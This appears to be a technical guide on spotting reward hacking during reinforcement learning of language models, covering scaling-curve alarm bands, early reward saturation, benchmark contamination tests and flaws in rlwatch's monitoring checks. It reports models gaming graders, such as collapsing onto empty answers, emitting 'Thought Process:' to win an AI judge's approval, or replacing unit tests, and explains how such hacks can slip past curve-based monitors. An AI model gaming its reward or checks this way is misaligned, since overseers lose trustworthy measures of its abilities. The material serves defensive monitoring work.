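| 500 | 0.370 | 0.321 |
| 2,000 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
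| 4,000 | 0.533 | 0.580 |
| 8,000 | 0.580 | 0.629 |
| 16,000 | 0.611 | 0.645 |

With B = 1, a new run that reaches a pass rate of 0.80 at 4,000 GPU-hours is 0.27 above the curve and 0.15 above the asymptote. If the fit is right, no amount of training with this recipe should produce that pass rate. A pass rate of 0.62 at 4,000 GPU-hours is below the asymptote but also suspicious, because the curve does not reach 0.62 until about 21,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as much training.

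### How the law was fitted

The law comes from experiments in which Khatri and colleagues compared training recipes, mainly on mathematics problems with an eight-billion-parameter model, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted it to the pass rate on their 1,000 held-out prompts, measured every 100 steps, rather than to training reward. Because fitting all the parameters at once was difficult, they tried every value of A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

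The fit left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about 1,000 steps or one pass through the training problems. Pass rates climbed quickly and almost linearly in that period before settling into the sigmoid. In the longest run, a curve fitted to measurements up to 50,000 GPU-hours was used to predict the rest of the run to 100,000. The predicted asymptote was 0.645, and the later measurements followed the curve closely. Starting the fit at zero or at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same asymptote.

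Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. On the same long run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an asymptote of 1.0, although the run levelled off near 0.65. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 0.74. The prediction was correct only when the fit used just late measurements, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

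The sigmoid and the power law agree only late in training. Once C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately A − (A − R₀)·C_mid^B / C^B, which is a power law. Earlier, the pass rate is still climbing steadily with each doubling of compute, and a power law can match that climb by placing its asymptote far above the observed pass rates. An asymptote of 1.0 gives a team no useful upper limit, because no pass rate can exceed 1.0.

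### Setting a tolerance band

Runs of the same recipe differ even without reward hacking, so the team needs to know how large a gap is normal. Khatri and colleagues ran their best recipe three times, found that the fitted asymptote varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and suggested a margin of 0.02.

That margin applies only to the asymptote. Midway through a run, small differences in speed matter more. In the example with B = 1, a run with a C_mid of 1,600 instead of 2,000 is 0.019 higher at 2,000 GPU-hours but only 0.007 higher at 16,000. The team therefore needs a separate tolerance at each checkpoint:

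1. Collect several runs of the same recipe and audit accepted rollouts from each, so that no run with widespread hacking gets into the baseline.
2. Fit the sigmoid to the held-out pass rate of each run, and read off the fitted value at each checkpoint.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of these values over the n runs.
4. Set the band to m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n), where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
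5. Fix the band before looking at the new run.

Suppose five runs have fitted values of 0.52, 0.53, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 at 4,000 GPU-hours. The mean is 0.534 and the standard deviation is 0.011. With t = 2.78, the 95% band runs from about 0.50 to 0.57, so a new run at 0.62 is outside it.

A 95% band narrows as runs are added, extending 5.0 standard deviations on each side of the mean with three runs, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten. Three runs are enough to catch a jump of 0.3 but may miss one of 0.05.

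Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An honest run has a 2.5% chance of being above a 95% band at any one checkpoint, so over 74 checkpoints it would be above the band about twice on average. Requiring two or three consecutive measurements above the band removes many of these alarms, but not those from an honest run that learns fast throughout.

A team without reference runs can look for outliers within the run itself. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, fitted the sigmoid to runs of a seven-billion-parameter model and gave each measurement a score:

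M = 0.6745 · (r − median(r)) / MAD

Here r is the measurement's distance from the curve, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the r values from their median. For ordinary scatter, M is roughly the number of standard deviations between r and the median. If the median of r is 0.001 and the MAD is 0.007, a measurement 0.02 above the curve has an M of 1.8, and one 0.09 above it has an M of 8.6.

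Ding and colleagues deleted measurements with outlier scores beyond a cutoff between 2.5 and 4 to keep noise from distorting their forecast. Their curves then predicted later measurements with a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. A team looking for reward hacking should inspect the outliers instead of deleting them, since the first measurements after hacking takes over would be among them. The method also needs the outliers to be a minority. If most of the measurements come from after hacking takes over, the curve fits those, and the earlier measurements get the high outlier scores.

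### Short runs

Many runs stop long before they level off, and a sigmoid fitted to such a run gives an unreliable asymptote. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler *log-linear law*, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, and again on mathematics and code. Then they fitted both laws to scores from the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350.

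Over the first 200 steps, the two laws fitted about equally well, so the early fits could not show which law would hold. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

The fitted asymptotes were also poor alarm thresholds. For the mathematics run on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best asymptote was 1.0, the highest value the researchers allowed. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted steps. A pass rate of 0.45 would be below the first limit and above the second, although both came from the same scores.

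In short runs, forecasting the next stretch of training is safer than estimating an asymptote. If the pass rate is 0.40 at step 50 and 0.46 at step 100, the log-linear law predicts 0.52 at step 200, so an observed 0.75 would be 0.23 above the forecast. Cheng and colleagues found such forecasts reliable on mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but less reliable on coding and planning. The law has no ceiling, so a forecast much further ahead would be too high for a run that is levelling off, and a rise caused by hacking could go unnoticed.

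Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small language models to solve chess puzzles. Of the four model sizes they used for reinforcement learning, only the smallest came close enough to a plateau to estimate an asymptote, so they used the log-linear law for their main analysis.

They also tested whether they could predict a run's curve without seeing any of it. They fitted their curve model to 35 of the 36 runs, predicted the remaining run from the trained model's size and amount of pretraining data, and repeated this for every run. The typical error was 0.019 in pass rate, or 0.010 if they also used the trained model's measured pretraining loss. When they left out all the runs of the largest trained model, the error on those runs was 0.048. A team could use such predictions for a new recipe,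 but would need a wider band for a model larger than any in its records.

### When the curve misleads

An expected curve holds only for one recipe and one starting model, so a team that changes either needs a new baseline. Khatri and colleagues found an asymptote of 0.610 for the standard version of their best recipe, 0.645 with longer answers and 0.710 with a larger model. In an earlier recipe, changing only the numerical precision raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Ding and colleagues found asymptotes of up to about 77 points for models first trained on 1,000 worked solutions, and up to 84 for models first trained on 889,000.

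Comparing training reward with a curve for held-out pass rate can also create a false anomaly. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe drops a problem from later passes once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, so the remaining training problems become harder than the held-out ones. They also gave rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. On that scale, a mean reward of 0.22 corresponds to a pass rate of 0.61.

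Unstable runs may not follow a sigmoid. Ding and colleagues tested a method that mixes imitation of example solutions with reinforcement learning, and its scores fluctuated so much that they used the highest one as the asymptote instead of fitting a curve. That would be risky in a run with reward hacking, because the highest score might come from the hack. Even the basic recipe that Khatri and colleagues started with became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a fit to its early part would not have predicted the rest.

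A sigmoid can also fit the reward curve of a hack. Cheng and colleagues derive both of their laws from a simplified model of how rewarded strategies spread, and hacks spread in the same way. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model is learning the intended task. If a team refits the curve after a jump, the new fit may have a higher asymptote and no longer show the jump as an anomaly.

The steepness of the fitted curve may still give the hack away. If a strategy starts at a share p₀ of rollouts and its log-odds rise at a constant rate, its takeover looks, near the midpoint, like a sigmoid with

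B ≈ ln((1 − p₀) / p₀)

as long as each step uses about the same compute. A hack that starts in one rollout in a thousand gives a B of about 6.9. In the large runs of Khatri and colleagues, B was between 1.1 and 2.4. But a hack that starts in 10% of rollouts gives 2.2, which is within that range, and an honest skill that starts out rare can rise just as steeply. Noise can also produce a steep fit when the total gain is small. The fits of Ding and colleagues include values of B up to 11.2, and the steepest came from runs that gained less than five points.

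A fit can also start too late to include the jump. In the LeetCode experiments where the model could replace the tests, hacking took over within 100 steps, while Khatri and colleagues start their fits at about step 1,000. A team that copied their procedure on such a run would discard the jump and fit a smooth curve to a model that was already hacking. Teams should keep the early measurements and take them more often than every 100 steps.

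Reference runs can contain the same hack. In an early version of those LeetCode experiments, every run ended in hacking, so the jump would have looked normal against a baseline of unaudited runs. Runs without hacking can also depart from the expected curve, as the robot-sorting model's reward did after its long plateau.

These four studies fitted their curves to compare recipes or forecast performance. None tested them as an alarm for reward hacking, so they give no rates of missed hacks or false alarms. A team can estimate both from its own audited runs by building the band from some of them and counting how many of the others cross it. A useful estimate needs many runs. If none of 40 honest runs crosses the band, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

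## Reward that reaches its ceiling early

A run's reward can flatten within a hundred steps, much earlier than expected, and then show nothing unusual for the rest of training. Four common causes are a hack that works on nearly every task, tasks that are too easy, a reward that mostly measures format, and problems the model memorised in pretraining. To tell them apart, a team can test the starting model with a prompt that suits it, run the trained model on fresh problems of similar difficulty, and have a strict grader score the rollouts.

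| Cause | Starting model's accuracy | Trained model's reward on fresh problems | Strict grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | Low | High | Low on old and fresh problems |
| Easy tasks | High | High | High on old and fresh problems |
| Format reward | Close to the trained model's | High | Little change from the start of training |
| Memorised problems | Higher on old problems than on fresh ones | Much lower than on old problems | High on old problems, low on fresh ones |

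### Hacks, easy tasks and format rewards

A hack pushes reward to its ceiling quickly when one trick satisfies the grader on every task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes ten runs in which an AI judge passed or failed answers to mathematics problems. Five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers. In another experiment the survey covers, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to accept. Reading a few rollouts is enough to find hacks like these, but subtler ones need an audit.

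Easy tasks leave little room for reward to rise. In *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.4% on counterfactual reasoning puzzles before reinforcement learning and 88.8% afterwards. Measuring pass@1 before training shows whether a task is already this easy for the model. Even runs scored by an exact checker can saturate within a few steps, so early saturation does not imply a flawed verifier.

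Guessing can also make multiple-choice tasks look easy. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that the number of options determines how often a random guess earns reward. If a model reasons wrongly on 60% of attempts and then guesses evenly among four options, guessing adds 0.15 to its average reward, compared with 0.06 for ten options.

A format reward saturates early because the model needs to learn only one habit that works on every task. Plotting each reward component separately shows this saturation, but learning a format can also raise a pure accuracy reward, as with the R1-Zero template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of the problems in MATH500 correctly when it received only the question, and 50.6% when the question came inside the model's official chat template. Trying several prompts on the starting model shows how much gain is possible without training.

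### A test for memorised problems

Those two scores come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), in which Wu, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether Qwen2.5 models had seen public benchmarks in pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and had it continue by always choosing the most likely next token. Then they counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

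| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the answer | Llama-3.1-8B completes the question | Llama-3.1-8B gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The last two benchmarks appeared after Qwen2.5's release. The completion figures are strong evidence of contamination, because reproducing a question's exact wording takes memory and hardly any mathematical skill. The answer figures are harder to interpret because this Llama model answered only 1.6% of MATH500 problems correctly even with the full question, so its 2.4% is little evidence about memory. A version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with full questions to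 15.0% with 60% of the text, while Qwen's fell only from 72.2% to 53.6%.

Lower scores on newer benchmarks are weaker evidence, because newer problems can be harder. When given full questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 7.0% on LiveMathBench, about a tenth of its MATH500 score. But the instruction-tuned Llama's score fell just as steeply, from 43.6% to 3.0%.

To get problems that no model could have seen, the researchers wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each for testing. The answers are often long decimals that the model rarely matches exactly, so the reward gave partial credit:

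r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 scores about 0.75.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on these fresh problems, and its average reward passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards raised the same model's score considerably on MATH500, but on the fresh problems they gave only small, unstable gains with five-step problems and almost none with ten-step ones. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

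### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already reported the effect on MATH500 in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of mathematics problems and changed only the reward rule. One rule rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded each rollout by coin toss. A third rewarded any answer inside a box, and a fourth rewarded a particular wrong answer that the model often gave. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

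| What earned reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Chosen wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| A coin toss | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Most of the gains in benchmark scores came within 50 steps, although random rewards worked more slowly. But the training reward in the coin-toss run stays near 0.5 whatever the model does. The experiment shows how much a model's accuracy can rise in a few dozen steps when the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

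The last column uses a different starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers understated them. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper by the chip company's research group, puts the better estimate for this model at 64.3%. Measured from there, the format reward produced no gain and the coin toss added 6.5 points. These gains may be underestimates, since better test settings might raise the trained models' scores as well. Still, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original work, reports that simply replacing the default prompt with one unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points.

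The gains also depended on the model and the benchmark. Random and wrong rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo-2, an open model with public training data. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate Qwen's training data, the uninformative rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This would be expected if Qwen had memorised the older problems, though each AIME set has only 30 questions.

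### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with uninformative rewards, about 90% or more contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points, so this tendency explains less than half of the gain from coin-toss rewards over the initial 49.4%.

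A February 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues attributes the spread of such habits to GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has risen 20% above its previous value, the rule blocks further increases but still allows decreases. Once the probability has fallen by 20%, the rule does the reverse. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below the lower limit of 0.68 and be raised again, but it can never reach the upper limit of 1.02. Under random rewards, the probabilities of very likely tokens would therefore tend to rise, while a token at 0.5 can reach both limits and would not drift.

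Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their random-reward runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and turning it off often improved results. The choice of algorithm seems to matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two algorithms without GRPO's shortcuts left accuracy flat under random rewards, as theory predicts, while GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple problem with two equally good choices, GRPO also drifted towards the choice more likely at the start.

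In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that uninformative rewards trigger recall of memorised answers. During training on wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned increasing probability to the correct answers to MATH500 problems, but decreasing probability to the full text of the problems and answers. For Llama, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues then identified neurons in the middle layers that seemed to trigger recall, and weakened them whenever a detector flagged a question as probably memorised. Of 128 MATH500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, it got 19 wrong again. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench didn't change.

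This is good evidence that some of the gain was recall, but it covers only 15% of the newly solved questions. The study also counted every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, although learning the answer format would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. One of its two contaminated benchmarks was MinervaMath, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed just 0.4% of the truncated questions in the earlier memorisation test.

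Other experiments found gains without contamination. In *Mirage or Method?*, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama could complete truncated questions from a set of puzzles about invented arithmetic operations. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score on these puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%, while correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. On cipher puzzles, correct rewards raised the score from 4.8% to 20.4%, but random rewards did not help. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to pass@k, which was already high on the arithmetic puzzles.

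Chen, Li and colleagues also report that random rewards helped a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers. In one run, its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because there were signs that both the original Llama and the stronger model had MATH500 problems in their training data.

The best evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested successive versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. A version from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later version, which had begun training on material selected for quality and for particular tasks, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between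 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, and only three of twelve versions from this later stage gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version of the model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy, as long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. Since the model never saw the training questions, the gain could not have come from recalling their answers.

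Contamination can explain part of the gain from random rewards on old benchmarks, but random rewards can also bring out a method or answer format that the model already had. As a control, a team can briefly train the same starting model with random rewards, repeating the run with several seeds because results vary so much between them. If the model's benchmark score rises nearly as much as it did with the real verifier, most of the improvement did not depend on the verifier's judgments.

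### Why memorised answers raise reward quickly

Reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's solutions before and after training on mathematics, and found that only 12.7% of the solutions after training used a strategy missing from 16 attempts at the same question before training. A memorised answer is an extreme case, because the model already gives it a high probability and training only has to elicit it.

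Under the logistic equation, if the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.24 per step, as they did for Prime Intellect's planted words, a problem that the model solves in 40% of rollouts reaches 90% after about 11 steps. One that it solves in 1% of rollouts takes about 28. The rise can be steeper if a single obstacle, such as an unfamiliar answer format, has kept many memorised answers from earning reward, because they all begin to earn it at about the same time once the model learns the format.

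This can produce the same reward curve as a hack. But the answers are correct, so neither an audit of only the final answers nor a strict grader on the same problems would find anything wrong. The reward is misleading only as an estimate of how the model would do on unseen problems.

### Testing a run for contamination

A team can combine four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Complete partial prompts.** Give the starting model the first 60% of each problem, without a chat template, and count exact completions. A much longer prefix makes the test less specific. With 80% of the text, both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama completed 5% of the LiveMathBench questions, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.
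2. **Use fresh problems.** Collect problems published after the model's training data ends, or generate them with a program. They should match the old ones in topic, length and answer format.
3. **Change the numbers.** Keep an old problem's wording, alter a number and recompute the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could complete and solve a MATH500 problem that asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the value 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7. If the exponent becomes 36, the answer is 8, and a model that still says 7 is probably reciting. An exponent of 30 would be useless, because the answer is 7 again.
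4. **Compare another model family.** Run a model with different training data on the old and fresh sets. If its score falls by as much, the fresh problems are probably just harder.

The partial-prompt test should use the earliest available version of the model, since later training can hide memorisation. The base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of truncated MATH500 questions, but the version trained further completed only 5.8%. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that contamination detectors' scores mostly fall after reinforcement learning. A low completion rate does not prove that the data is clean, because a model may remember a solution without remembering the question's exact wording.

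Suppose that reward on 400 old competition problems levels off at 0.82 by step 60, and the trained model scores 0.45 on 400 fresh ones. The gap is 0.37, and chance could account for a gap of only about 0.06. A comparison model from another family scores 0.50 on the old problems and 0.41 on the fresh ones, which suggests that the fresh problems are harder and lower scores by about 0.09. Without memorisation, the trained model might then have scored about 0.54 on the old problems. The remaining 0.28 could come from recall, and recall could account for more if the comparison model has also memorised some of the old problems.

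The remaining tests can confirm or overturn this reading. Suppose the starting model completes 31% of the old questions word for word and none of the fresh ones, and the trained model's score on old problems falls from 0.82 to 0.55 when the numbers change. Both results would suggest recall. A hack that works on any problem would have kept reward high on the fresh ones, because the verifier is the same for both sets. A strict grader should still check the old problems, because a hack could depend on something specific to them, such as an answer key that the model can read.

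If the run trained on the 400 old problems, testing the model on other old problems held out of training would show how much of the recall came from the run itself.

Real learning can happen in the same run. If the starting model scored 0.33 on the fresh problems with a good prompt, the trained model's 0.45 is a gain of 0.12. The team should report 0.45 as the model's accuracy on such problems and 0.12 as its gain, whatever the training curve shows.

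### After reward reaches the ceiling

Early saturation, whatever its cause, leaves few groups with mixed rewards for GRPO to learn from. If the model passes each task 97% of the time, a group of 16 completions has a 61% chance of being all passes, so about 12 of 32 groups affect the update. At a pass rate of 99%, only about five do.

Once reward reaches its ceiling, any remaining exploit has much more influence on training. Suppose the model always solves 29 of the 32 tasks in a batch and cannot honestly solve the other three. If one rollout on those three tasks hacks the verifier, its group is the only one with mixed rewards, so the whole update comes from that group. Prime Intellect's planted word likewise spread faster when the model could gain no more reward from the visible task.

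Some training set-ups add to the effect. Gupta and Joshi note that one common variant of GRPO discards groups in which all rollouts got the same reward. If the system then draws more tasks to replace them, it fills the batch with the few groups that still have mixed rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues modified their system to repeat the mixed-reward groups it had if there were still too few after drawing two batches. They did this because their tasks were too hard early in training, but on a saturated run the same rule would train the model on a rare hack several times in one step.

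A team that sees early saturation should therefore stop the run or replace the solved tasks with harder ones, and remove any tasks that the contamination tests flag. Before resuming, it should read the accepted rollouts in the groups that still have mixed rewards, starting with tasks where only one or two rollouts passed. In the 97% example, that means reading about 12 groups per step instead of 32.

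## Two clusters under pass/fail rewards

Looking for two clusters of rewards is a nearly useless test for cheating when every reward is 0 or 1. Some practitioners treat two clusters as a sign of cheating, and rlwatch, an open-source tool that monitors reinforcement learning runs and sends alerts, has this rule built in. Even per-prompt pass rates are hard to interpret, because uneven difficulty and ordinary training, like cheating, push them towards 0 and 1. When a run is close to saturation, for example, most tasks pass on every rollout and a few pass on none.

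### The rule in rlwatch

According to rlwatch's documentation page *Reward hacking proxy*, the tool runs two checks at every step. One tracks reward variance. It skips the first 50 steps, records a baseline over the next 20 and keeps it for the rest of the run. A variance above 3 times the baseline triggers a warning, and one above 6 times triggers a critical alarm.

The other check runs Hartigan's dip test on up to 200 individual rewards to see whether they could come from a single cluster. The tool warns if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that rewards from one cluster would look this split less than 5% of the time.

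Both checks assume that a hack used in only some rollouts first spreads the scores out and then splits them. rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes a third check, for slower hacking, which warns when mean reward moves in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. According to the page, honest learning can look the same. The check would rarely fire in a pass/fail run, because with a scatter of 0.06 between steps, mean reward often falls slightly even when the run is steadily improving.

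### How the dip test works

Sort the scores and plot, for each value, the share of scores at or below it. If the scores form one cluster, this cumulative curve has a single S shape, and if they form two, it has a double S, as *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections* (2018) explains. The dip is the distance between the observed curve and the closest curve that a single cluster could produce. *critband* (2026), which describes a Python package for such tests, credits Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) with the definition:

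D = min over F of [ max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| ]

Here Fₙ is the observed curve and F is any single-cluster curve. Suppose half the scores lie very close to 2 and half very close to 6. The observed curve rises to 0.5 near 2, stays flat, and rises to 1 near 6. A single-cluster curve cannot be steep, then flat, then steep again, so even the closest one differs from the observed curve by almost 0.25 at some point, and 0.25 is the largest possible dip.

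To turn the dip into a p-value, a program draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, where every value in a range is equally likely, and calculates the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. *Z-Dip* (2025), which proposes a standardised version of the test, describes the uniform distribution as the least favourable single-cluster case. For 200 scores, about 5% of uniform samples have a dip above roughly 0.04.

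### Why 0/1 rewards set off the alarms

The dip test is meant for continuous data, but pass/fail rewards take only two values. A single-cluster cumulative curve can jump at only one of those values, so it has to spread the other group's share over the space between them. The closest such curve is off by half the smaller group's share, and that gap is the dip. If the verifier accepts a quarter of rollouts, the dip is 0.125. With 200 rewards, rlwatch would warn whenever the verifier accepts between about 8% and 92% of rollouts. Most runs are in that range from the first step, whether or not the model has ever hacked.

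The variance check fails differently, because honest improvement can greatly increase the variance. The variance of a 0/1 reward with pass rate p is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25. If an honest run's pass rate rises from 5% to 50%, its variance increases by a factor of 5.3. If the pass rate rises from 2% to 50%, the factor is 12.8.

| Pass rate at baseline | Variance at baseline | Warning fires at a pass rate of | Critical alarm fires at a pass rate of |
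|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 6% | 14% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 17% | Never |
| 10% | 0.090 | Never | Never |
| 25% | 0.188 | Never | Never |

The same check misses hacks in runs that start with a higher mean reward. If hacks raise the mean from 0.25 to 0.70, the variance rises 12%, from 0.188 to 0.210. If they raise it from 0.30 to 0.99, the variance falls by 95%.

rlwatch's documentation recommends a higher multiplier for sparse 0/1 rewards. That would silence some false alarms, but the variance depends only on the pass rate, so the check can never reveal anything that mean reward does not already show. The tool's other advice, to read the model's rollouts before changing any training settings, is sound.

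The variance of a whole batch also mixes two quantities. If pₜ is the pass rate on task t and p̄ is the average over tasks, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ across tasks

The first term measures disagreement between rollouts on the same task, and the second measures how much tasks differ. If every task passes half the time, the terms are 0.25 and 0. If half the tasks always pass and the rest never do, they are 0 and 0.25. The batch variance is 0.25 in both cases.

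### When difficulty alone produces two clusters

A common way to model differences in task difficulty is to assume that the tasks' true pass rates p follow a beta distribution, with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). The density has one hump when a and b are both above 1. When both are below 1, it is U-shaped, with pass rates concentrated near 0 and 1.

A team sees only how many of a task's G rollouts passed, not the task's true pass rate. That count follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. The table shows its predictions for 16 rollouts per task when the mean pass rate is 0.5.

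| a and b | Standard deviation of pass rates | Tasks with 0 of 16 passes | Tasks with 8 of 16 | Tasks with 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.8% | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 14.0% | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 27.8% | 2.0% | 27.8% |

The distribution of pass rates becomes U-shaped once its standard deviation exceeds about 0.29. This threshold stays between 0.28 and 0.30 for means between 0.25 and 0.75. With 200 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.35, a dip test on the pass rates would give a dip statistic of about 0.06 and reject a single cluster, even without reward hacking.

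Real task sets can be this uneven. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examines Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B attempted 64 times each. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and its pass rates on the rest varied widely. In random groups of eight attempts at a problem, 43% were all passes or all failures, compared with the 39% expected if pass rates followed a beta distribution with a and b of 0.5.

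A team can work out the U shape to expect from its own starting model. Let m be the mean pass rate, V the variance of the observed pass rates across tasks, and G the number of rollouts per task. Then

ρ = (G·V / (m(1 − m)) − 1) / (G − 1)

and a + b = 1/ρ − 1. Suppose m is 0.30 and the observed pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.36 over 16 rollouts, so V is 0.13. This gives ρ = 0.59 and a + b = 0.69, which splits into a = 0.21 and b = 0.48. About 40% of tasks should have no passes and about 8% should have 16. If 20% of tasks pass all 16 times before any training, smooth variation in difficulty is a poor explanation, and the team should check those tasks for memorised answers or a verifier that accepts almost anything.

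### How training empties the middle

Reinforcement learning makes the U shape more pronounced. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all identical, which happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ for a task with pass rate p and a group of G rollouts. A task with a 5% pass rate has no success in eight rollouts about two-thirds of the time. After four visits of eight rollouts each, there is still a 19% chance that the model has never passed.

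The effect can stall a whole run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model solved 0.08% of GSM8K attempts under one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contain only failures, and 200 training steps would produce about 40 useful groups out of 6,400. A better prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups would contain both successes and failures if all questions were equally hard. Their difficulty varies, so the true share is probably lower.

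Mixed groups do not all have the same influence. Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards, the GRPO update from one task is

g = (√(k(G − k)) / G) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

where k is the number of passes, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions that make the passing and failing rollouts more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight rollouts it is 0.50 for four passes, 0.33 for one pass, and 0 for none or eight. Averaged over random groups, a task with a 50% pass rate gets about four times the push of a task with a 5% pass rate. Tasks in the middle therefore move most, and since they move upwards, the middle empties.

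Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where each task's pass rate should end up. The analysis treats training as a series of rounds. In each round the model fully optimises the GRPO objective, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, the pass rate after round n satisfies

L(pₙ) = L(p₀) + 1 / (β · √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))

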